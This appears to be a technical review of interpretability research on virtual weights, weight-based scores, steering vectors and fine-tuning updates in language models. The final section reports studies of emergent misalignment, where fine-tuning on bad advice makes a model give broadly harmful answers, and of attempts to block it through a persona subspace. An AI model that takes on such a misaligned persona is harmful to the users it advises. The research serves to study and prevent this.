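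They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. In the table, an input is either one of the 4,096 tokens or one of the 1,024 positions.

| Family | What each weight connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current input to a possible next token | 21.0 |
| Tokens→Features | The current input to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 |
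| Tokens→OV→Logits | An attended input to a possible next token, through one head | 83.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An attended input to a transcoder feature, through one head | 83.9 |
| QK | Two inputs, whose pairing raises or lowers one head's attention score | 104.9 |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded one has about 331 million weights. Training could not set these weights independently, because changing one entry of the embedding matrix changes thousands of them. For the same reason, researchers can delete a single virtual weight only in the expanded model.

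### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is the estimated change in the model's output distribution if the weight were removed, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is actually removed, so a positive value means the weight was helping.

Let a be the vector of contributions that a weight makes to all the logits on one token of text, and let p be the model's output probabilities there. Effectiveness is

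½ E[Var_p(a)]

where the variance is taken over the vocabulary with probabilities p, and E averages over the text. The formula is a second-order approximation to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, it becomes

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

Here s is the source's activation, which is 1 when the source is the current token. The factor p_j(1 − p_j) makes a weight ineffective if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

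Suppose a token makes up one in a thousand tokens of text. A weight of 2 from that token to a continuation with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.21, or 0.00042. A weight of 4 to a continuation with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.00000008. The second weight is twice as large but about 5,000 times less effective.

Helpfulness also has an exact formula for weights that lead directly to a logit. If t is the token that really comes next, removing the weight changes the loss at that position by

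Δℓ = log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1[j = t]

where the last factor is 1 if j is the correct token and 0 otherwise.

Helpfulness is interventional evidence even when this formula replaces a second run of the model, because the formula gives the exact result of the removal. Effectiveness only estimates the result of an intervention, using weights, activations and probabilities from ordinary runs, so it is a static test, although it needs much more than the weights. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. They could measure helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and reliably determining the sign of the average can take a billion tokens.

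The estimate can be far too low for weights that suppress a token. If a weight contributes −6 to a logit and leaves that token with a probability of 0.001, the approximation gives 0.018 nats as the effect of removing the weight. Removal would actually raise the token's probability to 0.29, and the exact KL divergence is 0.33 nats, about 18 times the estimate. This may explain why ranking by effectiveness did not beat ranking by size for negative Features→Logits weights, the one exception that Turner and colleagues report. For weights leading to a transcoder feature, they reduced the problem by calculating whether the feature would switch on or off without the weight.

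### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". Of the three routes to the logits, the direct route from the current token and position ranks "Mrs" first, the attention heads rank "ely" first and the MLP ranks "ATION" first. "E" has the highest total score because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The last term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero. Because the weight is positive, the first term is always negative, so removing the weight lowers the loss wherever it has any effect. The weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", so it does little harm.

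Turner and colleagues argue that the weight would have no reason to be large if training could set it directly. This is convincing evidence of interference because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the weight. However, they also find that other routes lower the score of "utions" enough to make it unlikely. Removing one weight at a time measures its effect while the others still offset it. If two large weights cancel, this test can make one look harmful and the other helpful, even though removing both would change nothing.

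Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations. At the top of the list, this order mostly matches the order by helpfulness. Weight size is only weakly related to helpfulness here, and a static search that kept the few largest weights would have missed the connection that helps complete the word.

### When large weights can be read directly

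Large weights are sometimes informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". These connections make sense, and the largest ones are quite helpful. Sorting the connections by effectiveness instead of weight gives nearly the same list.

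Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script, and those connections are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness ranks these weights lower but leaves other harmful weights among the helpful ones. The same check can thus give a sensible answer for one feature and a wrong answer for another in the same model, and the sizes of the weights don't show which answer is wrong.

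A third feature activates strongly only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code that repeat similar declarations. Its largest positive Tokens→Features weights come from positions, and its weight from the newline token is small. A reader of these weights would conclude that the feature detects a position in the context.

The positions also reach the feature through attention, and this second input almost exactly cancels the first. Turner and colleagues recorded both inputs in 271 contexts. When one input rose by one unit, the other fell by 0.993 on average, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variation. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

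The useful information is in the negative weights. Attention gives the feature similar amounts of evidence that the text is code at newlines and at other whitespace. The other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the feature, so it needs more evidence to activate there. Newlines have no such penalty, so only they activate it strongly. Sorting by effectiveness brings the negative weights to the top.

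For a learned direction, the equivalent mistake would be to find a large overlap with one writer and miss another writer that cancels it. Summing the contributions along the direction on ordinary text, as Makelov and colleagues did for individual heads, would reveal the cancellation. The weights alone would not have revealed it in the one-layer model because one of the two inputs depends on attention.

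### How much of the model is interference

To see whether these examples are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, spread across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but the most effective weights were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking the weights by size instead gave a smaller and less consistent gap, with both helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude.

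We would expect this pattern because training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight only if the weight has a noticeable effect. Effectiveness is therefore most reliable for the strongest connections and of little use for deciding whether a moderately effective one helps.

They then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Before removal, the loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

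| Share of virtual weights removed | Weights remaining | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. When only 1% of the virtual weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

These results confirm that most of the connections are dispensable, but the rest are far too many to inspect. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The helpful weights' total effect was about 13 times that of the harmful ones, so interference is widespread but does the model fairly little harm.

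Turner and colleagues estimate that the helpful effects are also concentrated, with 2.43% of the weights accounting for 90% of the total helpfulness and 13.6% for 99%. Even 2.43% is about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. They suspect that no other way of scoring individual weights would give a much smaller model, and that finding a better set of features is more promising.

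Their estimate adds up the effects of removing weights separately, which may not match the effect of removing many together. A method that learns which components to keep as a group could find a smaller set. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a single ranking of a model's components by randomly varying how many are left intact at each training step. The ranking therefore reflects what each component contributes when others are missing. This takes more compute than a static score, but it addresses the problem of weights that compensate for each other.

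### From one layer to larger models

There is good reason to expect interference in larger models, which can have even more vocabulary tokens per dimension of the residual stream. The tiny model has 16 tokens per dimension. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B has over 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, which is about 31 tokens per dimension.

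The same comparison suggests that individual interference weights could be weaker there. The formula given earlier puts the smallest possible typical overlap at 0.06 in the tiny model and about 0.015 with 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. A wide model would then have many more unintended connections, each smaller relative to a perfectly aligned one. Whether they hide the real connections depends on how strong those are, which we can't learn from a one-layer model.

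The percentages from the pruning experiment are even less likely to carry over. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, and in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, longer training made the interference weights more structured. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to more than one thing, which may spread their helpful connections over too many targets. Normalisation and additional layers add indirect effects that the six families don't include.

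A weight that does nothing useful on training text may still act on unusual input. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* explains that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because most features are inactive, but an attacker can construct inputs that combine features in ways natural data never does. An artificial change to the hidden state could also make such a weight act, so the weight resembles a dormant subspace.

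### Correcting for features that are never active together

Anthropic researchers had seen signs of interference in larger models before this experiment. Turner and colleagues recall that many virtual weights in Anthropic's 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. In an 18-layer research model, this was true even of many connections above the 99.9999th percentile of positive weights.

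If a target is inactive whenever its source is active, a positive weight between them has probably never changed the target's value, but a strong negative weight may be the reason the target is inactive. These counts were therefore suggestive, but no one had measured whether the unused connections affected the loss.

Two corrections multiply the virtual weight V_ij from source i to target j by a measure of how the two features behave on ordinary text. With a_i and a_j as their activations,

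ERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)]

TWERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average contribution while the target is active. Its target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because features are often harder to interpret when they are weakly active.

Suppose a source is active on 1% of tokens, always with a value of 2. It has a weight of 5 to one target, but the two are never active on the same token, so both corrected scores are 0. It has a weight of 0.5 to a second target, which is active on half of the source's tokens and on 2% of all tokens, always with a value of 1. This second connection has an ERA of 0.005 and a TWERA of 0.25, so both corrections rank it above the first. But if the first weight were −5 and kept its target inactive, both scores would still be 0, and the corrections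 would hide a connection that matters.

The corrections can also overrate weak connections. Two features that often occur together for some other reason get a high score even if the weight between them is tiny. The correlated activations of aligned neuron pairs in GPT-2 small could likewise have a cause other than the connection between the neurons.

Results from small models still support using these scores. In the one-layer model, a version of expected attribution gave scores quite similar to effectiveness, which tracks helpfulness among the strongest weights. Olah and colleagues compared size, frequency of use and the two kinds of attribution with the measured loss effects in their toy model. They considered the low-compute scores much more promising when judged by how much of the total helpful effect they recovered than by how many individual weights they classified correctly.

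Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make a similar correction to the overlap between two features that write to the same state:

I_ij = ρ_ij π_ij M_ij

Here ρ is the dot product of the features' unit directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Keeping the three factors separate preserves information lost in their product. For example, with ρ = 0.2, two features active together on 10% of inputs with M = 1 have the same interference as two active together on 0.1% of inputs with M = 100. Costa and Tolooshams stress that the sign of I_ij doesn't show whether the overlap helps or harms later computation.

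Neither kind of correction would expose the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in their three-unit network. If we treat the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 as a source, its activation on an input x is x/√2 and its weight to the output is √2. Its average contribution is therefore the average of x, the same score as the unit that actually carries the signal.

### Interaction strengths between parts of attention heads

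One alternative is to split up the weight matrices instead of the hidden states. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction V and writes along one direction U. It trains them so that each input needs only a few, and so that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. During training, an adversary searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

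In the attention layers, they computed a static interaction strength for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent:

(± ‖V_Q‖ U_Q)ᵀ R_τ (± ‖V_K‖ U_K)

R_τ is the rotary rotation for two tokens τ positions apart, so each pair has a separate score for every distance. The signs come from each subcomponent's average activation on the text where it matters, so the score isn't computed from weights alone. Bushnaq and colleagues then standardised the scores within each head across all pairs and distances.

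The strongest results concern subcomponents q:316 and k:329 in layer 1. Across several heads, they interact strongly between nearby tokens and weakly or negatively at greater distances. This suggests they make each position attend to recent text. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect.

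That ablation doesn't isolate the pair, since q:316 also interacts with other key subcomponents. In a second check, the researchers subtracted only this pair's contribution to the attention score, which they could do because the score is an exact sum over pairs of subcomponents. Attention to the recent past disappeared again. The static score therefore identified a connection with a large effect on attention, although neither check measured the effect on the model's loss.

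Subcomponents q:316 and k:329 matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so their connection is almost always in use. Subcomponent q:308 is more informative about static scores because its partners are often absent. It activates on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", and interacts strongly with k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds mainly to "there". It usually matters in "it is" or "there is". In "he was", its activation is high, but it usually makes no difference to the output because there is no matching key.

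The contribution on a given input is the weight-based interaction multiplied by the activations of both subcomponents, so even a strong interaction contributes almost nothing when either activation is near zero. Unlike the connection from "IN" to "utions", this one has a plausible function but is inactive on some inputs. A static score can't distinguish these cases. Here the distinction came from running the model on examples and comparing the sentences where q:308 mattered with those where it did not.

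The pair's strong connection can also retrieve the wrong word when it is active. For example, a linking verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, even a distant one.

Static scores may work better for these subcomponents than for the tokens and features of the one-layer model, because the training has already selected parts that matter when others are removed. But the comparison is uneven, because Bushnaq and colleagues examined a few of the strongest pairs in one layer, whereas Turner and colleagues scored every weight in their model. Turner and colleagues also expect similar interference when subcomponents from different layers communicate through the residual stream. Testing that would require removing randomly chosen pairs that interact strongly, including pairs with no obvious interpretation.

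## Trained steering vectors and fine-tuning updates

The one-layer model's virtual weights had to be sorted into useful connections and interference. A vector added to the hidden state, or an update to the weights, avoids that problem when it has been trained to alter the model's behaviour, because we already know it has an effect. We still need to find out whether we can tell from the weights how it produces that effect.

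### One vector trained on mathematics

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, added a single vector to the residual stream after one layer, at every token position, and trained it by reinforcement learning while keeping the model's weights fixed. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and training adjusted the vector to make the correct ones more likely. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks when the models sampled their answers.

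| What training changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector after the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector after the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector after the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| A vector after every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Part of the gain comes from less random answers. When the untrained models always choose the most likely token instead of sampling, Qwen reaches 24.8% and Llama 21.5%. When tokens are chosen this way, the last-layer vector raises Qwen to 38.7% but Llama only to 21.6%, so Llama's vector may do little more than make the model's choices less random.

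### Reading the last-layer vector through the unembedding

After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding W_U remain. The product W_U diag(γ)s, where γ is the normalisation's gain, therefore shows which tokens the vector s promotes and by how much, up to a scale that varies with position. The unembedding is the only component that reads s here, apart from the effect of s on σ, which matters for entropy neurons. Sinii and colleagues left out the normalisation, including γ, and compared s directly with each token's row of W_U.

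In Qwen, the best match was "To", with a cosine of 0.37. Qwen's stream has 3,584 dimensions, so if the rows for its roughly 152,000 tokens were random, the best match would have a cosine of only about 0.07. In Llama, the best matches were "final" at 0.12 and "Step" at 0.11, and random rows would again give a best match of about 0.07. The rest of Llama's top ten scored 0.08 or 0.09. Most were variants of "final" and "Step", but this adds little evidence, because variants of a word tend to have similar rows.

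They then compared the next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. "To" gained the most in Qwen and "Step" gained the most in Llama, mainly as the first word of the answer. The vector is the same at every position, but a higher logit matters only where the token is already plausible, as with the one-layer model's virtual weights. So the weights can identify a promoted token, but finding where it appears requires the probabilities from ordinary runs. In the ranking from Llama's weights, "final" also came slightly above "Step".

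In the best test, Sinii and colleagues left out the vector and started the untrained Qwen model's answer with "To". Accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Starting with "Step" also helped Llama. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding the first word worked even better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later words. Training on a different set of problems produced vectors that promoted the same two tokens.

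For Qwen, the static measurement predicted the behavioural result. It picked out one token from the whole vocabulary, and that token alone reproduced most of the gain. The prediction for Llama was much weaker. The prefix test also leaves a quarter of Qwen's gain unexplained. Applying the vector everywhere except at the first token would show whether that quarter comes from later positions.

### Tracing a vector from an earlier layer

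Multiplying a vector added at an earlier layer by W_U gives only its direct effect on the logits, because later heads and MLP layers also read the vector. Sinii and colleagues measured the change each vector caused in the residual stream at the last layer. In Qwen, this change had a cosine similarity of at most 0.24 with the vector trained at the last layer, but the average changes caused by any two earlier vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The earlier vectors therefore have similar effects on the final stream, and these differ from the effect of the last-layer vector.

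Normalisation can also stop a vector from working. In Qwen, vectors after layers 23 and 24 reached about 21%, while those after neighbouring layers exceeded 35%. Training a vector just after the normalisation at the input of layer 25 largely restored the gain. A static test that ignored this normalisation could have overestimated how much such a vector can affect the layer.

The second-to-last vector is easier to trace because only one layer follows it. That layer first adds the output of its attention heads to the stream, then the output of its MLP. Sinii and colleagues took the trained vector and changed where it entered:

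- Adding it after the whole layer left only the direct path to the unembedding. Accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector in both models.
- Adding it between the attention heads and the MLP kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. The MLP is therefore an important reader.
- Supplying it to the queries, keys or values of one head at a time showed which heads mattered. In Qwen, the values of head 1 made up the missing gain, and no other single input had much effect. No single head made up the difference in Llama.

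The path through the values is simple enough to calculate from the weights. A head's attention weights a_j add up to 1, so if every position carries the extra vector s, and we ignore normalisation, the head writes

Σ a_j W_OV(x_j + s) = Σ a_j W_OV x_j + W_OV s

The head adds the same vector, W_OV s, wherever it attends. Adding W_OV s to the stream just before the MLP would have the same effect. In line with this, a new vector trained at that point reached 38.8% in Qwen and 19.9% in Llama, similar to the original vectors. So a vector can work without attention, but Llama's original vector lost about 30% of its gain when it skipped the heads.

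The MLP's response is harder to calculate because each neuron multiplies two inputs, as in the models that judged true and false statements. When Sinii and colleagues added Qwen's vector just before the MLP, it again promoted "To" at the start. Later in the text, it favoured words about working through a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", along with newlines and the symbol that begins a Python comment.

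These experiments use interventions to identify which components read the vector. Sinii and colleagues didn't compare the results with overlaps between the vector and the matrices that read it. A simple comparison would rank the last layer's heads by the length of W_OV s and check whether head 1 comes first in Qwen.

### Where fine-tuning changes the weights

Fine-tuning can also change the components that read a vector. When Sinii and colleagues moved complete sets of vectors from three base models to their instruction-tuned versions, the vectors gave 55–94% of the improvement that the instruction-tuned models got from their own vectors. But vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse. Fine-tuning evidently preserves much of a model's response to these directions, but not always.

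Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, examined the weight changes directly. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions or human preferences. For each update ΔW, they divided the gain-weighted overlap with a chosen k-dimensional subspace by its chance level:

enrichment = (‖ΔWΠ‖² / ‖ΔW‖²) / (k/d)

Here Π is the projection onto the subspace. For matrices that write to the stream, Π goes on the left of ΔW instead. A value of 1 is what chance would give.

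They used two 50-dimensional reference subspaces. The input subspace contains the directions along which a layer's inputs vary most on ordinary text. The prediction subspace contains the directions to which the unembedding responds most strongly. The table gives average enrichment over 14 comparisons covering seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

| Updated matrices | Input subspace | Prediction subspace |
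|---|---|---|
| Reading: queries and keys | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Writing: attention and MLP outputs | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The reading updates were more enriched in the input subspace than in the prediction subspace in all 14 comparisons. But the concentration is modest in absolute terms. In a 4,096-dimensional model, an enrichment of 2.08 puts 2.5% of the update's squared weight in the input subspace.

### Why reading updates follow the inputs

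The asymmetry follows from how gradients work. If a matrix computes y_t = Wa_t for each token t, and δ_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to y_t, the gradient for the matrix is

Σ δ_t a_tᵀ

For a query or key matrix, a_t is the normalised stream, so each row of the matrix's gradient is a weighted sum of hidden states, and directions with large variance tend to receive large updates. For a writing matrix, the update's direction in the stream comes from δ_t, so it depends on what would reduce the loss.

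This makes k/d a weak baseline for the reading updates, for the same reason it was weak for variance. Almost any training should produce enrichment in the directions in which the inputs vary most. Ruscio and Thompson found this in Pythia-410M, where the updates from late pretraining had an enrichment of 3.30. They also briefly trained separate copies of the model, and the reading updates had an enrichment of 6.91 for ordinary text, 3.52 for example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and 3.74 for pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

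A shuffling test gives the clearest evidence that a high score reflects the statistics of the inputs and can't show what the model learned. Pairing each token's δ_t with the hidden state of another token destroys the connection between an input and the correction it requires, yet the gradient's enrichment in the text run fell only from 10.0 to 9.8. The shuffled gradient would be a better baseline than random orientation.

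A score near 1 is also easy to misread as a lack of structure, when the structure may lie outside the chosen reference subspace. During supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-1B, 50 of 2,048 directions held 55–59% of the variance in the gradients at the writing matrices' outputs. Those directions overlapped the prediction subspace by only 0.026–0.029, compared with 0.024 by chance.

Ruscio and Thompson then tested whether enrichment predicts which matrices fine-tuning must change. They trained one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of trainable parameters for each. Training only the query and key matrices reduced the loss by 0.205 nats, compared with 0.244 for the writing matrices, 0.250 for the value and MLP input matrices, and 0.248 for all of them together. The query and key matrices have the most enriched updates in ordinary fine-tuning but were the least effective when trained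 alone, so enrichment did not predict which group could learn the new behaviour.

### An edit along a concept direction

Another experiment tested a direction taken from the unembedding. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the normalised unembedding rows for a set of capitals, continents and chemical elements, then scaled the average to a unit vector u. They edited every attention and MLP output matrix by

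W → W − ½u(uᵀW)

This rank-one change halves what each matrix writes along u. In two base Llama models, the log-probability of the target words fell by 3.01 and 3.43 nats, making them about 20 and 31 times less likely. In six of eight fine-tuned models, it fell by 1.94–2.81 nats. Random directions changed it by at most 0.02 nats on average.

A repeat of the test in Pythia-410M compared the concept edit with random edits of the same size, because larger edits could have larger effects whatever their direction. The concept edit lowered the log-probability by 3.8–4.1 nats, while random edits lowered it by about 0.02–0.03. Random directions within the prediction subspace also had almost no effect. An edit's effect therefore depends on its particular direction, not only on whether it lies in a strongly read subspace.

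Some of the effect came from directions that the unembedding reads less strongly. About 48% of u's squared length lay in the prediction subspace. Editing along that part alone lowered the target words by 3.0–3.6 nats but roughly doubled or tripled perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on other text. Editing along the rest lowered the target words by 1.3–1.5 nats without measurable damage.

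In most models, the unembedding weights correctly predicted which words the edit would suppress, so components still write along these directions after fine-tuning. But the edit doesn't test the enrichment measure, because u comes from the unembedding rather than a fine-tuning update. Where the two can be compared, enrichment doesn't predict the size of the edit's effect. In OLMo-2-7B, the edit lowered the target words by 2.65 nats after supervised fine-tuning but by only 0.03 after the subsequent DPO stage. Writing enrichment in the prediction subspace was 1.11 in both versions, and reading enrichment in the input subspace was 1.71 and 1.70 respectively.

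Looking at the DPO stage alone doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The DPO update had a writing enrichment of 1.29 in OLMo, where the edit failed, and 1.15 in the related model Tulu, where it still worked. Two cases are too few to tell whether the difference matters. Ruscio and Thompson also couldn't explain the OLMo failure by the change to the model's unembedding.

### Keeping fine-tuning out of a persona subspace

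Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a subspace behind this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The differences between the hidden states gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace at each of three layers.

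Removing this subspace from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Removing this subspace also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained to give, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

He then applied the same projection to the weight gradients, which prevented the writing matrices from changing along the persona subspace. This restriction made no difference: the rate was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it, although removing the subspace from the hidden states had prevented the misalignment.

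A writer's output along the subspace is VᵀWa, where V spans the subspace, W is the writer's weight matrix and a is its input. Both results can hold because the restriction keeps VᵀW fixed but not a. If W already writes a persona signal in response to some feature, fine-tuning can strengthen that feature in an earlier layer and increase the signal without changing any weight along V. Nadaf didn't test this route. In a third version, he kept only the part of the gradient along the subspace, and 11.5% of answers were misaligned. Updates along the subspace can evidently contribute to misalignment, but fine-tuning can produce it without them.

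A later edit also failed to remove the disposition. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the writing matrices and then added a persona signal to the hidden state. Misalignment appeared at the same dose as without the edit. This was expected, because the edit changed the writing matrices and the added signal goes directly to the reading matrices. Surprisingly, when he extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the subspace he had removed. Some component that the edit didn't reach must still have been writing to it.

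### A second subspace with a different result

Nadaf built another subspace, the eight-dimensional "write core", from the weight updates of models that others had fine-tuned into misalignment. Preventing a new fine-tune from writing to it lowered the misalignment margin by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The margin is the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, averaged over test questions.

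This is weaker evidence than the result from the hidden states. The reduction had p = 0.033 when he counted test items separately, but p = 0.052 when he grouped related prompts, the analysis he prefers. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The restriction also sharply reduced the model's ability to portray a competent bad character on request, but the random restriction did not.

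He uses static overlaps to explain why his edits to already trained weights failed. When applied to the writing matrices, the persona subspace overlaps with the misalignment direction at about chance level and accounts for only 0.3% of the fine-tuning update. The update is about a hundred times more concentrated in the write core. These figures fit the outcomes, but some concentration in the core is expected because he built it from updates that had produced misalignment. He also offered the explanation after seeing the edits fail, so the overlaps did not predict the failure.

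The two training restrictions are hard to compare directly. Nadaf didn't measure the overlap between the persona subspace and the write core, and he acknowledges that treating them as two sides of one structure is his interpretation. He also measured the main outcomes differently, using a judge's ratings of written answers for the persona subspace and the log-probability margin for the write core, and he warns against comparing these outcomes. All the measurements come from one model. To test the contrast properly, one would first measure how much of an ordinary fine-tuning update falls in each subspace, then predict which restriction should matter more and score both with the same measure.
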